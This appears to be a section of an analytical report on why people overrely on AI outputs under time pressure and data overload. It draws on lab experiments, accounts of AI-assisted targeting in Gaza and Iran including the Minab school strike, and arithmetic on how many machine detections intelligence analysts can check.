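Some of that variation is chance, because each unhurried participant saw only about six wrong or second-best recommendations. A rough correction leaves a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Someone one standard deviation above the average would accept about 40 percentage points more of the system's errors than someone one standard deviation below it, which is about twice the effect of the clocks.

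These differences also lasted through the session. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied, first for the opening ten minutes and then for the last ten. Their statistics imply that about two thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with the half expected by chance. The group that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI system alone and the people without advice, with or without the clocks, but the group that overrelied more did not reliably beat both.

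Among the pathologists, reliance scores were about 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. This difference is as large as the effect of the countdown, and the gap between the least and most experienced groups would be three times as large. However, only two people had under five years' experience, and experienced pathologists may differ from junior ones in other ways.

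A deadline mainly affects people who accept some of a system's advice and reject the rest. People who already accept nearly all of it can't accept much more when hurried, and people who distrust the system on principle, like some of the missile planners, may ignore it however much time they have. In pilot studies for the puzzles, many participants said that they either ignored the AI system or relied on it heavily.

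It isn't clear what makes a person overrely. The personality questionnaires that Swaroop and colleagues used did not significantly predict overreliance. People who overrelied may have been worse at the puzzles or less interested in them, and 20 minutes is too short to show a lasting trait. A manager also has more control over a deadline than over her analysts' habits, and a tight deadline can affect the whole team.

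Organisations that want to identify analysts who rely too much on machine outputs should probably test them under time pressure. In the first puzzle experiment, overreliance in the opening block predicted later overreliance only when that block was timed. The untimed result comes from just 41 people and may not hold up in a larger group, but it is a reason not to assume that an analyst who checks carefully in a quiet week will also do so in a crisis.

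## What do accounts from military targeting show?

None of the experiments described so far tested analysts choosing real targets in a war. Most evidence about them comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously, about Gaza from 2023 and Iran in 2026. They describe pressure that no laboratory could create and errors that killed people. But nobody planted errors or had a comparison group work at an easier pace, so an account of hasty checking doesn't by itself show that haste caused the errors.

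### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, described software that the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His report for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to produce targets. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. They also said that, early in the war, the army let officers adopt its lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just to make sure that the person was male.

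In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock explains that the Lavender software gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the probability that they belong to or are close to a militant group. The army can set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a target. To verify a score, an officer would have to look at the phone records, movements and contacts that produced it.

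Abraham's sources said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to a militant group. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked in error. Confirming that a target is male can reveal an error only when the target is a woman or girl, so an officer could spend five minutes on this check and still miss that the software had marked the wrong man. In the cost-benefit model, the chance that such a check finds an error (q) is close to zero for most errors, so extra time would have helped only if officers had used it to check something else.

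The well-known figure of 20 seconds rests on very few people's estimates. The Guardian received the same testimony, and its report, reposted by Ednews, quotes a Lavender user who spent 20 seconds per target and handled "dozens of them every day". This may be the same officer. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes B., one of Abraham's sources, as saying that verification took "just a few seconds".

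The number of targets alone doesn't explain why the checks were so short. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, and an eight-hour shift spent only on approvals would have allowed eight minutes for each. The officer presumably had other work, and said that the method saved a lot of time. But the officer may also have seen no reason to spend longer on each target when the army didn't require it.

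B. also said that the officers did checks at first. This is the closest these accounts come to a comparison over time, and it suggests that checking became shallower. But the officers also gained experience with the software over that time, so they may have checked less because they trusted it more, even if their workload had not changed.

### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described its information systems as tools for analysts and said that analysts have orders to examine targets independently and verify that the strikes are lawful. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it strikes only military targets and operatives and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution.

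*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the two accounts are partly compatible. In both, software brings together information about a person before a human approves the target. It is unclear how much analysis and vetting takes place in between. People could be ordered to examine every target and still habitually approve them in seconds, just as some students in the life-support simulation followed wrong diagnoses even though the experimenters had told them to check.

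The accounts still conflict about human review of targets. Abraham's sources say officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence, while the IDF says its analysts must conduct independent examinations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. A log of which records officers opened before approving each target would settle much of the dispute.

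### Other reasons for short checks in Gaza

Political leaders wanted the army to strike more targets than it had approved. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an account in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he said he did not care about targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

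Such a demand could reduce checking in several ways. It puts officers under time pressure, because they must approve more targets each day. Commanders could also lower Lavender's threshold to get a longer list, which would add people with lower scores and probably more errors. Finally, commanders who demand bombing regardless of targets are telling officers that a wrong strike matters less. In the cost-benefit model, this lowers L, the loss from accepting a wrong output, and an officer who accepts a low L has little reason to check even on a quiet day.

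Later testimony suggests that the army did accept greater harm to civilians. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises an article in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, in which former intelligence personnel said the army had greatly loosened its targeting rules after 7 October 2023. To kill one Hamas commander, it bombed several occupied buildings, expecting to kill or wound about 100 people. An army that knowingly accepts such a toll may also take less care to identify people correctly.

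One veteran told Haaretz that the army brought reservists who had never served in intelligence into its targeting directorate, where they searched for minor targets and marked people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. Untrained reviewers may not know how to check a target even when they have time. The Facebook example suggests that officers also accepted weak evidence when they chose targets themselves instead of relying on software.

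Other work since 2024 has added detail but has not isolated the effect of time. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding concerns the quality of the outputs more than how officers checked them. In the documentary *Naza* (2026), soldiers describe the army's methods, but Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not fully independent of his earlier report.

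The Gaza accounts are fairly good evidence that some officers approved targets after very brief and shallow checks. They are weaker evidence that heavy workload caused this, because the permissive rules and the political demand could have produced the same checks.

### A thousand strikes in a day did not require a thousand checks that day

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a Washington Institute analysis by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, an average of about 320 a day after the first day. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's language model Claude provided an additional layer of reasoning. Klare's *AI Plays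 Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials also credited Maven with helping to choose weapons.

The number of strikes in a day doesn't show how many targets analysts reviewed that day. A team that prepares 20 targets a day for 50 days has 1,000 ready, and the air force can strike them all on the fifty-first day without anyone rushing a review. How many Iranian targets US Central Command had prepared before the war does not seem to be public, but many of the first targets struck must have come from existing files. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old.

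Pressure on analysts probably grew as the military used up its prepared targets. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (11 March 2026), the think tank's AI specialist Noah Sylvia said that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly. By July, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House that the list was mostly exhausted. Staff who must find new targets during a war resemble the analyst with forty boxes and a noon deadline more than staff working from a peacetime list do. But the best-documented error occurred on the first day of the war.

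Faster software can leave more time for checking, depending on how planners use the hours it saves. Brennan cites Cooper's statement that AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds. A Bloomberg investigation, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives a more specific example. Staff once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they served an operation's objectives, and Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Planners could have used that time to examine recent satellite images, or to add more targets, in which case each target would have received no more attention than before.

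### The school at Minab

On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Iranian state media gave a higher toll. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

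The military had several chances to notice the problem. The table combines the accounts that anonymous officials and other sources gave to Bloomberg and CNN. The last column is an assessment of whether time pressure explains each failure.

| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened | Effect of time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 | The analyst's note went into a system with no link to the main database | None apparent |
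| Analysts updated old records before the war | They gave priority to mobile and more dangerous sites and did not reach every fixed one | Likely |
| Software alerts called for new verification | Commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly | Direct |
| A civilian-harm team could have reviewed the site | Cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk Central Command's team from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site | None apparent |
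| Staff could have checked the information in Maven | Some expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information | Possible |

Time pressure may explain why nobody checked the record again in the last days of February, when the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming attack shortened the time for finalising targets. But nobody had corrected the record in the years before the war either, so time pressure can't explain why it was wrong.

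Whether the Minab strike was an AI error is also debatable. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. That output was wrong, but the software may have processed the record as its makers intended. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Anyone who had taken the same record from a paper list would have made the same mistake.

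Officials involved in the investigation nevertheless told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI. Their main example is that staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Someone who expected this could take the absence of a warning to mean that the record was current, which resembles an omission error. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter.

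In CNN's account, commanders made the opposite mistake by ignoring alerts that the Pentagon's target-development platform already had for records needing new verification. If both accounts are right, people relied on one system to warn them while disregarding correct warnings from another. The alerts may have done little to help them choose what to check. If most of the old fixed sites had one, an alert wouldn't have distinguished the school from hundreds of real bases, and checking them all would have delayed the attack.

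The military has not published its own explanation. TRT World's *One of the most devastating military errors* summarises the preliminary findings, which the New York Times reported in March. Investigators believed that Central Command had generated the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, but did not yet know why nobody had verified the data. Cohen (2026) reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that a US official told CNN Central Command had received the full investigation's findings in April. The official said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

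O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November. A Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the incident remained under investigation, and a senior administration official said that the United States does not target civilians. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. They found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

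The claim that haste contributed to the strike therefore depends mostly on anonymous officials describing a report the public can't read. Their accounts are specific and largely consistent, which makes them credible. But Bloomberg and CNN may have spoken to some of the same people, and an official who blames the deadline or the staffing cuts may be shifting responsibility to political leaders.

### Could people keep up?

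Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in Iran largely worked as programmed, but that the people operating them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that operators had exceedingly little time to review the intelligence and confirm that a target was legitimate, though he did not say how much. He also said that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many potential targets as possible. If he is right, militaries will tend to use the time that software saves to produce more targets rather than to review each one for longer.

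Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. His description fits Minab, where an old assumption about the site remained in the database and the military acted on it quickly.

In another case, the machine output was more clearly wrong. Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article recounts a CNN report that AI-produced intelligence led the US to believe wrongly that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the mistake only after forces had moved to compel an inspection. People accepted a wrong output, but the summary does not mention a deadline or a heavy workload, so the case does not show that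 pressure made them do so.

People can also misidentify a target under pressure without any AI advice. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that subsequent investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. So when a busy crew using software makes a fatal mistake, the mistake alone does not show that the software caused it. Estimating the software's effect would require comparing similar crews with and without it, at the same workload.

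*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there in December 2017. Maven was the Pentagon programme behind the later software. The study reports more civilian harm after Maven arrived and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. But the military keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms assisted. Comparing the two periods also can't by itself separate the software's effect from changes in the rules for strikes, the number of strikes or the people the military was trying to hit. One of the programme's leaders described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts of the time, which suggests that permissive rules may have mattered.

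Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm labourers and maimed a third man. The commander had reason to decide quickly during a raid. The Pentagon never released the results of its second review of the case, so it is unclear what anyone checked before the attack.

### Would the same people have checked more at a slower pace?

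Accounts like these can establish how long a review took, what the reviewer looked at and how fast the military was striking. To show that pressure reduced checking, they would also need to describe the same people, or similar people with the same rules and software, when they had less to do. B.'s remark that officers did checks at first provides only part of that comparison. Daly's simulation did make the comparison, and people with a heavy load accepted more advice they had reason to doubt. However, the participants were novices and the simulation had no planted errors.

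A rise in the number of wrong strikes can't replace this comparison, because it may reflect only a rise in the total number of strikes. If one in every hundred targets that reviewers approve is wrong, 100 strikes a day would include one wrong strike and 1,000 would include ten, even if reviewers checked each target just as carefully. The figures would show that reviewers had become less careful only if the share of wrong strikes rose while the share of wrong targets on the original list stayed the same.

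Journalists and investigators also tend to examine strikes that went badly wrong. They rarely reconstruct a hurried review that correctly rejected a target, so published cases can make haste look more dangerous than it is. Errors also occur outside mass campaigns. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because the military misidentified its target.

Armed forces could make a better comparison from their own records. If targeting software logs when each reviewer opens a file and which images she views, investigators could compare her busy days with her quiet ones, much as Griffiths and colleagues compared air traffic students with themselves. To learn which of the targets she approved were wrong, they would also need careful assessments of ordinary strikes as well as disasters.

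Even Minab did not receive the usual assessment. Cohen's sources said the first two stages were finished within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN the separate investigation was meant to replace it. The sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used the findings to avoid similar mistakes.

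## Does the volume of data leave time for checking?

Analysts can't check every machine output if the software produces outputs faster than they can review them. Whether it does depends on how many outputs need checking and how long each check takes. Writers on intelligence often cite enormous volumes of data to suggest that analysts already can't keep up, but those totals usually don't measure either of these things.

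"Unverified" can also mean different things. A satellite may photograph the depot every day while most of the photographs go unopened. Software may mark a vehicle in one of them and send the result straight to a commander before any analyst sees it. Or an analyst may look at the software's marking for a few seconds and confirm it without studying the vehicle's outline or comparing older images.

If nobody opens a photograph, analysts may miss a real vehicle, but they won't add a false one to the briefing because of it. A machine output that goes out unseen can add a false one, though a label can at least warn the reader. An output that an analyst only glances at is the most misleading, because the record shows that she reviewed it and the reader will reasonably assume that she checked it.

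### How much can forty analysts check?

The share of outputs that a team can check is

share = C ÷ (N × t)

A team can check every output and have time left over if C / (N × t) is above 1, where C is the team's checking capacity in minutes, N is the number of outputs and t is the number of minutes per check.

Suppose software gives a team of 40 analysts 10,000 detections a day, and each analyst has six usable hours. The team then has 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, a day for checking. At three minutes each, checking all the detections would take 30,000 minutes, so the team could check 48 per cent of them. To check every detection, the analysts could spend an average of no more than about 86 seconds on each.

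One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target in Gaza. At that rate, the analysts could look at all 10,000 detections in about 56 hours, less than a quarter of their time, and a manager could truthfully report that people had reviewed every one.

Suppose 10 per cent of the detections are wrong. As in the earlier example, a full check finds 80 per cent of errors and a quick look finds 25 per cent. If the analysts pick detections at random for full checks, the 5,200 they leave unchecked contain about 520 errors. They also miss 96 of the 480 errors in the detections they check, so about 616 errors get through. The table compares this with other ways of using the same team.

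| | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks of 4,800 detections picked at random | 384 | 616 |
| Quick look at all 10,000, then stop | 250 | 750 |
| Quick look at all 10,000, then full checks at random in the remaining time | 458 | 542 |
| Full checks of the 4,800 riskiest detections | 640 | 360 |

The analysts miss the most errors if they stop after the quick look. But the quick look catches more errors per minute than a full check, so it is a good first step if they spend the remaining 184 hours on full checks. (The third row assumes that a quick look and a full check together still find 80 per cent of errors.) If the quick look found only one error in twenty, the analysts would catch about 328 errors by combining the two, and would do better to use full checks alone.

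A daily average can also overstate how much checking is possible, because spare time in the afternoon can't be used to check detections before a noon briefing. If 5,000 of the detections arrive in the two hours before the briefing, the team has 4,800 minutes for them, enough to check 32 per cent.

### Checking the riskiest outputs first

In the last row of the table, the analysts have some idea where the errors are. Many detectors attach a confidence score to each output. In this example, the 4,800 detections with the lowest scores contain 800 of the 1,000 errors. Analysts find 640 of them with full checks, and the unchecked detections contain 200 errors instead of 520. The team still checks only 48 per cent of the detections, so that percentage alone is a poor guide to how many errors get through.

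In the cost-benefit model, the benefit of checking a detection depends on both the chance that it is wrong and the loss from accepting it if it is. A detection with a low confidence score is therefore not always the one most worth checking. A label with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong and a loss of 10 has an expected loss of 3. A label with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and a loss of 1,000, perhaps because someone may bomb the site, has an expected loss of 20. Sorting by confidence would put the first label ahead of the second, even though the second should be checked first because its expected loss is higher.

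When analysts have more detections than they can check in a day, the best alternative use of the time spent checking one detection is often to check another. They should then start with the detections for which a check prevents the most loss per minute (p × q × L ÷ t) and stop when time runs out.

Any such ordering also fails when the software gives wrong labels high confidence scores. If the other side sets out 100 decoys and the software labels all of them vehicles with high confidence, a team that checks low scores first will leave all 100 unchecked. If the team chose labels at random instead, it would check about 48 of the decoys.

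### What the documented figures measure

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery and makes maps for the US government. It was taking in 70,000 new data points per second in 2023, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication. The piece presents this as part of the flood of information that analysts now face.

The figure of 70,000 events a second almost certainly comes from a talk by Gary Buchanan, NGA's chief information officer, who was describing cybersecurity data. According to Defense One's *Swamped with cybersecurity data, NGA hopes ChatGPT-like tools can help* (2023), the events reach the agency's cybersecurity centre from 126 data sources on four networks. They amount to about six billion a day, and staff use them to defend computer networks. Imagery analysts don't have to confirm them, so the figure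 doesn't belong in an estimate of how much imagery analysts can check.

A more relevant figure is "the millions of detects we get a day", which Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed NGA until 2025, cited in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). In an earlier public conversation, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, he put NGA's whole staff at about 16,000, including many people who are not imagery analysts.

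These two numbers give a rough upper limit on the time available to check each detection. "Millions" means at least two million. If all 16,000 employees spent six hours a day only on checking, they would have just under three minutes for each of two million detections. If 2,000 employees did the checking, a hypothetical number, they would have about 22 seconds per detection, or could spend three minutes on each of 12 per cent of them.

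So people at NGA can't be giving every detection a full check, but many detections probably never matter to anyone. If software marks the same parked lorry in ten successive images, it produces ten detections, but an analyst interested in the lorry may need to check it only once. Maven, the programme whose software produces detections for NGA, also had 20,000 active users across the armed forces by May 2025, and some of them presumably check what they use. Whitworth's "millions" doesn't show how many detections end up in a report or a target file, which is the number that would matter most.

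NGA also assesses the software as a whole. By May 2025, it had accredited two models under a scheme for reviewing how developers document, train and test their models. But analysts can't tell from a model's accreditation which of its detections are wrong.

People could check everything in some data streams. Whitworth said that NGA's Maritime Safety Office categorises 1,100 automated messages a day. If each took three minutes to check, that would be 55 hours of work, which ten people could do with six usable hours each per day. A single total for all of an agency's data would hide the fact that it can have time to check its shipping warnings but not its vehicle detections.

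The pressure will probably grow. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, told a congressional subcommittee that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Edwards (2026) reports in *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, had added more than 200 satellites in two years. If the invented team's detections tripled to 30,000, it could check only 16 per cent of them. Detections may not grow as fast as data, however, because sharper images of the same depot take up more storage without adding vehicles.

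More accurate software would only partly make up for this. If the error rate fell from 10 to 3.3 per cent while the number of detections tripled, there would still be about 1,000 errors a day. Because they would be spread across three times as many detections, 4,800 random checks would cover 160 of them instead of 480, leaving 840 unchecked instead of 520.

Older warnings about volume mostly concerned images that nobody looks at. In a 2017 speech published by Breaking Defense, Robert Cardillo, then NGA's director, estimated that it would take eight million imagery analysts to examine by hand the commercial satellite images expected over the next 20 years. A year later, in NGA's *GEOINT 2018 Symposium* (2018), he joked that the agency would be short by "roughly 7.999 million". (Federal News Network gives the estimate as six million.) The sheer number of images explains why NGA wanted software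 to search them, but the estimate doesn't measure how many analysts NGA needs to check what the software finds.

Data also went unseen before the software existed. In Cardillo's early career, as he told Federal News Network, "either a human exploited it, or it didn't get exploited", and images that nobody had time to examine went into the library. Software that searches those images can find vehicles that everyone would otherwise have missed, even if nobody checks what it leaves unmarked. However, Albon (2025), in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*, reports Whitworth's warning that processing could fall behind without more computing power.

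### Reports that no person has touched

Some outputs now routinely go out without a person seeing them first. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that Whitworth told a conference in June 2025 that NGA was circulating intelligence products made entirely by machine. Each carries a standard label reading "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. The label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image or distributed the product. This matters because verification is not a worry in the same way when an analyst wrote the report and software only sent it out.

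Whitworth said the label lets commanders, the defence secretary and the president assess the risk and ask further questions. In effect, it moves the decision about whether to check from the analyst to the reader. A president is unlikely to examine the image himself, but the label might prompt him to ask someone else to.

Whitworth did not say how many such products NGA circulates, so their existence does not establish that outputs usually go unseen. He also said that in targeting, warning and navigation, a person may still need to double-check the machine's work.

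The label applies only to reports that are entirely machine-made. A report no longer qualifies once an analyst has confirmed a box after a two-second glance, but it may contain nearly as many errors as one she never saw. A reader who treats the missing label as a sign of careful checking will trust such a report too much.

### Posts and videos take longer to confirm

An analyst can often check a box on a satellite image by reopening the image. Checking a social media video that claims to show tanks at a depot takes more work, because watching it again doesn't reveal whether someone filmed it there, filmed it that week or generated it with software. She has to look for the original upload, match buildings and roads to satellite images, compare the weather and shadows with the claimed date, and find a second witness who didn't copy the first.

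If this takes half an hour, the 40 analysts can check 480 items a day. That is 4.8 per cent of 10,000, a tenth of the share they could check with images. The half hour is a made-up figure, and actual times range from two minutes for some posts to days for others. Part of the delay also comes from waiting for evidence. If the only good confirmation is tomorrow's satellite pass, extra staff can't get it any sooner, so the capacity formula will make the problem look easier to solve than it is.

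Grouping duplicate posts can save an analyst a lot of checking. If 500 accounts have posted the same video, she needs to check it only once, provided that the software has grouped the copies correctly. But a summary that describes 500 posts of one false video as 500 reports can mislead her, because it makes a single source look corroborated.

Jen Sovada, a retired Air Force intelligence officer who now works for the technology company Claroty, said in an interview summarised by ExecutiveBiz that too much data combined with automation is dangerous when analysts lack discipline and scepticism. She expects deepfakes and other synthetic media to make this worse, and says AI works in open-source intelligence only if analysts can question its output. These are an executive's opinions, not measurements, but limited time threatens analysts' ability to question what AI produces.

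### What professional analysts missed in 2,000 documents

Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, watched professional intelligence analysts deal with more text than they could read, a problem familiar to such analysts. One told them that he had once had 24 hours to report everything known about a country's command structures. A keyword search gave him 42,000 documents, and he estimated that he could scan 15,000 messages in a day. At that rate he could scan about 36 per cent of them in the time he had, spending less than six seconds on each even if he worked all 24 hours.

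In the study, ten analysts with 7 to 30 years' experience had to explain why Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket blew up in June 1996 and what the consequences were. (The cause was an error in software reused from an older, slower rocket.) None of them had followed the subject at work. They used ordinary keyword search on a database of about 2,000 news reports and articles, most of them relevant. The machine output was a list of documents, with no AI system to recommend an answer.

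The researchers left out two of the ten participants. One had investigated the wrong satellite failure, and the other refused to finish without a printer, because he normally found discrepancies by comparing documents on paper.

The other eight analysts narrowed the material in much the same way. They started with a few keywords and added words or dates until the list looked manageable, at 22 to 419 documents. They chose 4 to 29 of these to open, based on titles and dates, and relied heavily on one to four. One analyst's first search returned 725 documents. He limited it to those published after 1 June 1996, which left 419. He opened 28 and based most of his briefing on three.

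Patterson and colleagues had identified nine documents as especially informative. All eight analysts missed some of these without knowing it, but four relied on at least one. On average, these four spent 78 minutes on the analysis and read about 22 documents, and they said nothing inaccurate in their briefings. The other four averaged 32 minutes and 7 documents. Three of them made six inaccurate statements between them, and the fourth made none.

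The researchers think persistence explains the difference, and they found little evidence for nine other explanations, including search skill and knowledge of the subject. But each group had only four people, and no one assigned them more or less time, so persistence remains a reasonable guess. The analysts who read for longer may also have been more careful in ways that nobody measured.

The deadline did not directly stop any of the analysts from reading more. The sessions lasted three to four hours, and no analyst spent more than 96 minutes on the analysis. One stopped after seven documents because he judged from the remaining titles that he would find nothing new. He made three inaccurate statements, more than anyone else. The capacity formula gives the maximum amount people can check, and these analysts stopped well before reaching it.

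Their inaccurate statements had three sources:

- **Assumptions.** One analyst said that insurance would cover the satellites on board. It usually does, but these were unique research satellites on a new rocket's first flight, and had no insurance.
- **Inaccurate reports.** Two analysts read the same two conflicting accounts of why the rocket swivelled. One didn't notice the conflict and repeated the wrong account. The other noticed, and chose the later report from the more authoritative source.
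- **Outdated reports.** An analyst said that the satellite programme was over, as a scientist had said the day after the accident. Seven months later, news reports said that engineers would rebuild all four satellites, but he had not opened any of those reports.

Confirming each claim with two independent sources would probably have caught the first two kinds of error. It might not have caught the outdated claim, because two good sources from the same week in June could both have been right at the time. The database record behind the strike at Minab was outdated in the same way.

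The analysts described careful ways of corroborating information, such as printing reports and marking each theme with a highlighter. During the exercise they mostly dropped these methods or used much reduced versions, and they said they tended to do the same at work when their workload was high. The evidence about their work is only their own account, though they were experienced professionals describing their jobs. The study also had no comparison with a lighter workload.

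### A filter's omissions are harder to check than its alerts

The analysts in the Ariane study could judge the documents on their lists, but they couldn't tell from the lists what the search had left out. Software that selects images or reports creates the same problem. An analyst can check an alert by examining the item the software marked, but to find omissions she has to search through nearly all the data, because the software leaves most of it unmarked.

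In *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth said that the objects NGA looks for may take up one part in five million of an image, adding that he had blurred the exact number. An analyst can check a box the software has drawn by looking at that one part, but has to search the rest of the image to check that the software missed nothing.

Errors among unmarked images are also usually rarer, so each one takes longer to find. If one alert in ten is false, the analyst has to check ten alerts on average to find an error, which takes half an hour at three minutes each. If one unmarked image in a hundred contains a vehicle that the software missed, she has to search a hundred images on average to find one, which takes five hours at the same pace. Searching a whole image almost certainly takes longer than checking one box, so five hours is probably an underestimate.

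MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* quotes Rear Admiral Michael Baker of NGA, who said in June 2026 that he would run computer vision on an image before an analyst studied it. "The computer's already helping me to know which images to look at," he said. An analyst who uses the computer's selection can correct a false detection when she sees it, but she has little chance to catch an object the computer missed in an image she never opens.

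Baker also described how analysts' observations go back into the AI systems to improve them. If those observations come mainly from images that the software selected, the software will receive many corrections of false alerts and few of missed objects. It could then raise fewer false alerts but keep missing the same kinds of objects. Analysts can prevent this by also searching some images that the software ranked low, but this takes time from other checks, and most of these searches will find nothing.

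In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, Woods, Patterson and Roth argue that software should organise data before anyone selects from it, and should display each event in relation to the others. For the depot, that might be a timeline of every image, marked or not. The analyst could then see that the software had marked vehicles there every day for a month but none since Tuesday, which would give her a reason to open Wednesday's image.

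### Where does the saved time go?

NGA's leaders expect automation to give analysts more time to think. In 2017, Cardillo wanted to automate 75 per cent of analysts' repetitive tasks, according to a blog post by the satellite company Maxar. In NGA's *GEOINT CONOPS 2022*, a plan for the agency's future work, he wrote that automation would "create space" for staff to anticipate behaviour and deliver insights. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, Whitworth's successor, said in May 2026 that AI handles the volume and speed while people supply critical thinking and context (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT*, 2026).

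An analyst who no longer has to search every image for vehicles does have more time to study doubtful images. But none of these statements mentions checking the machine's outputs as the purpose of the saved time, and an agency can easily use that time for something else.

If automation saves each of the 40 hypothetical analysts an extra hour a day and they spend it checking, they can do 800 more checks, and the share of detections they check rises from 48 to 56 per cent. If they spend the same hour on other work, and the agency runs the software on more images and raises the number of detections to 12,000, the share falls to 40 per cent.

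NGA's examples are mostly of increased output. Whitworth said the agency had produced 7,500 new maps of Latin America in about seven and a half weeks, a job that would once have taken seven and a half years. On its website, NGA reports that analysts in its Office of Geography generated "60 years of products" in one year. Whitworth also said the agency was publishing its key reports nearly eight times as often as three years earlier, though he attributed this to world events, not automation.

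NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that the agency wanted to get information to analysts in minutes instead of hours so that they could quickly pass it to decision makers (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for ‘always-on’ intelligence*). Analysts could spend the time saved on checking before they send a report, but the decision maker would then have to wait longer for it.

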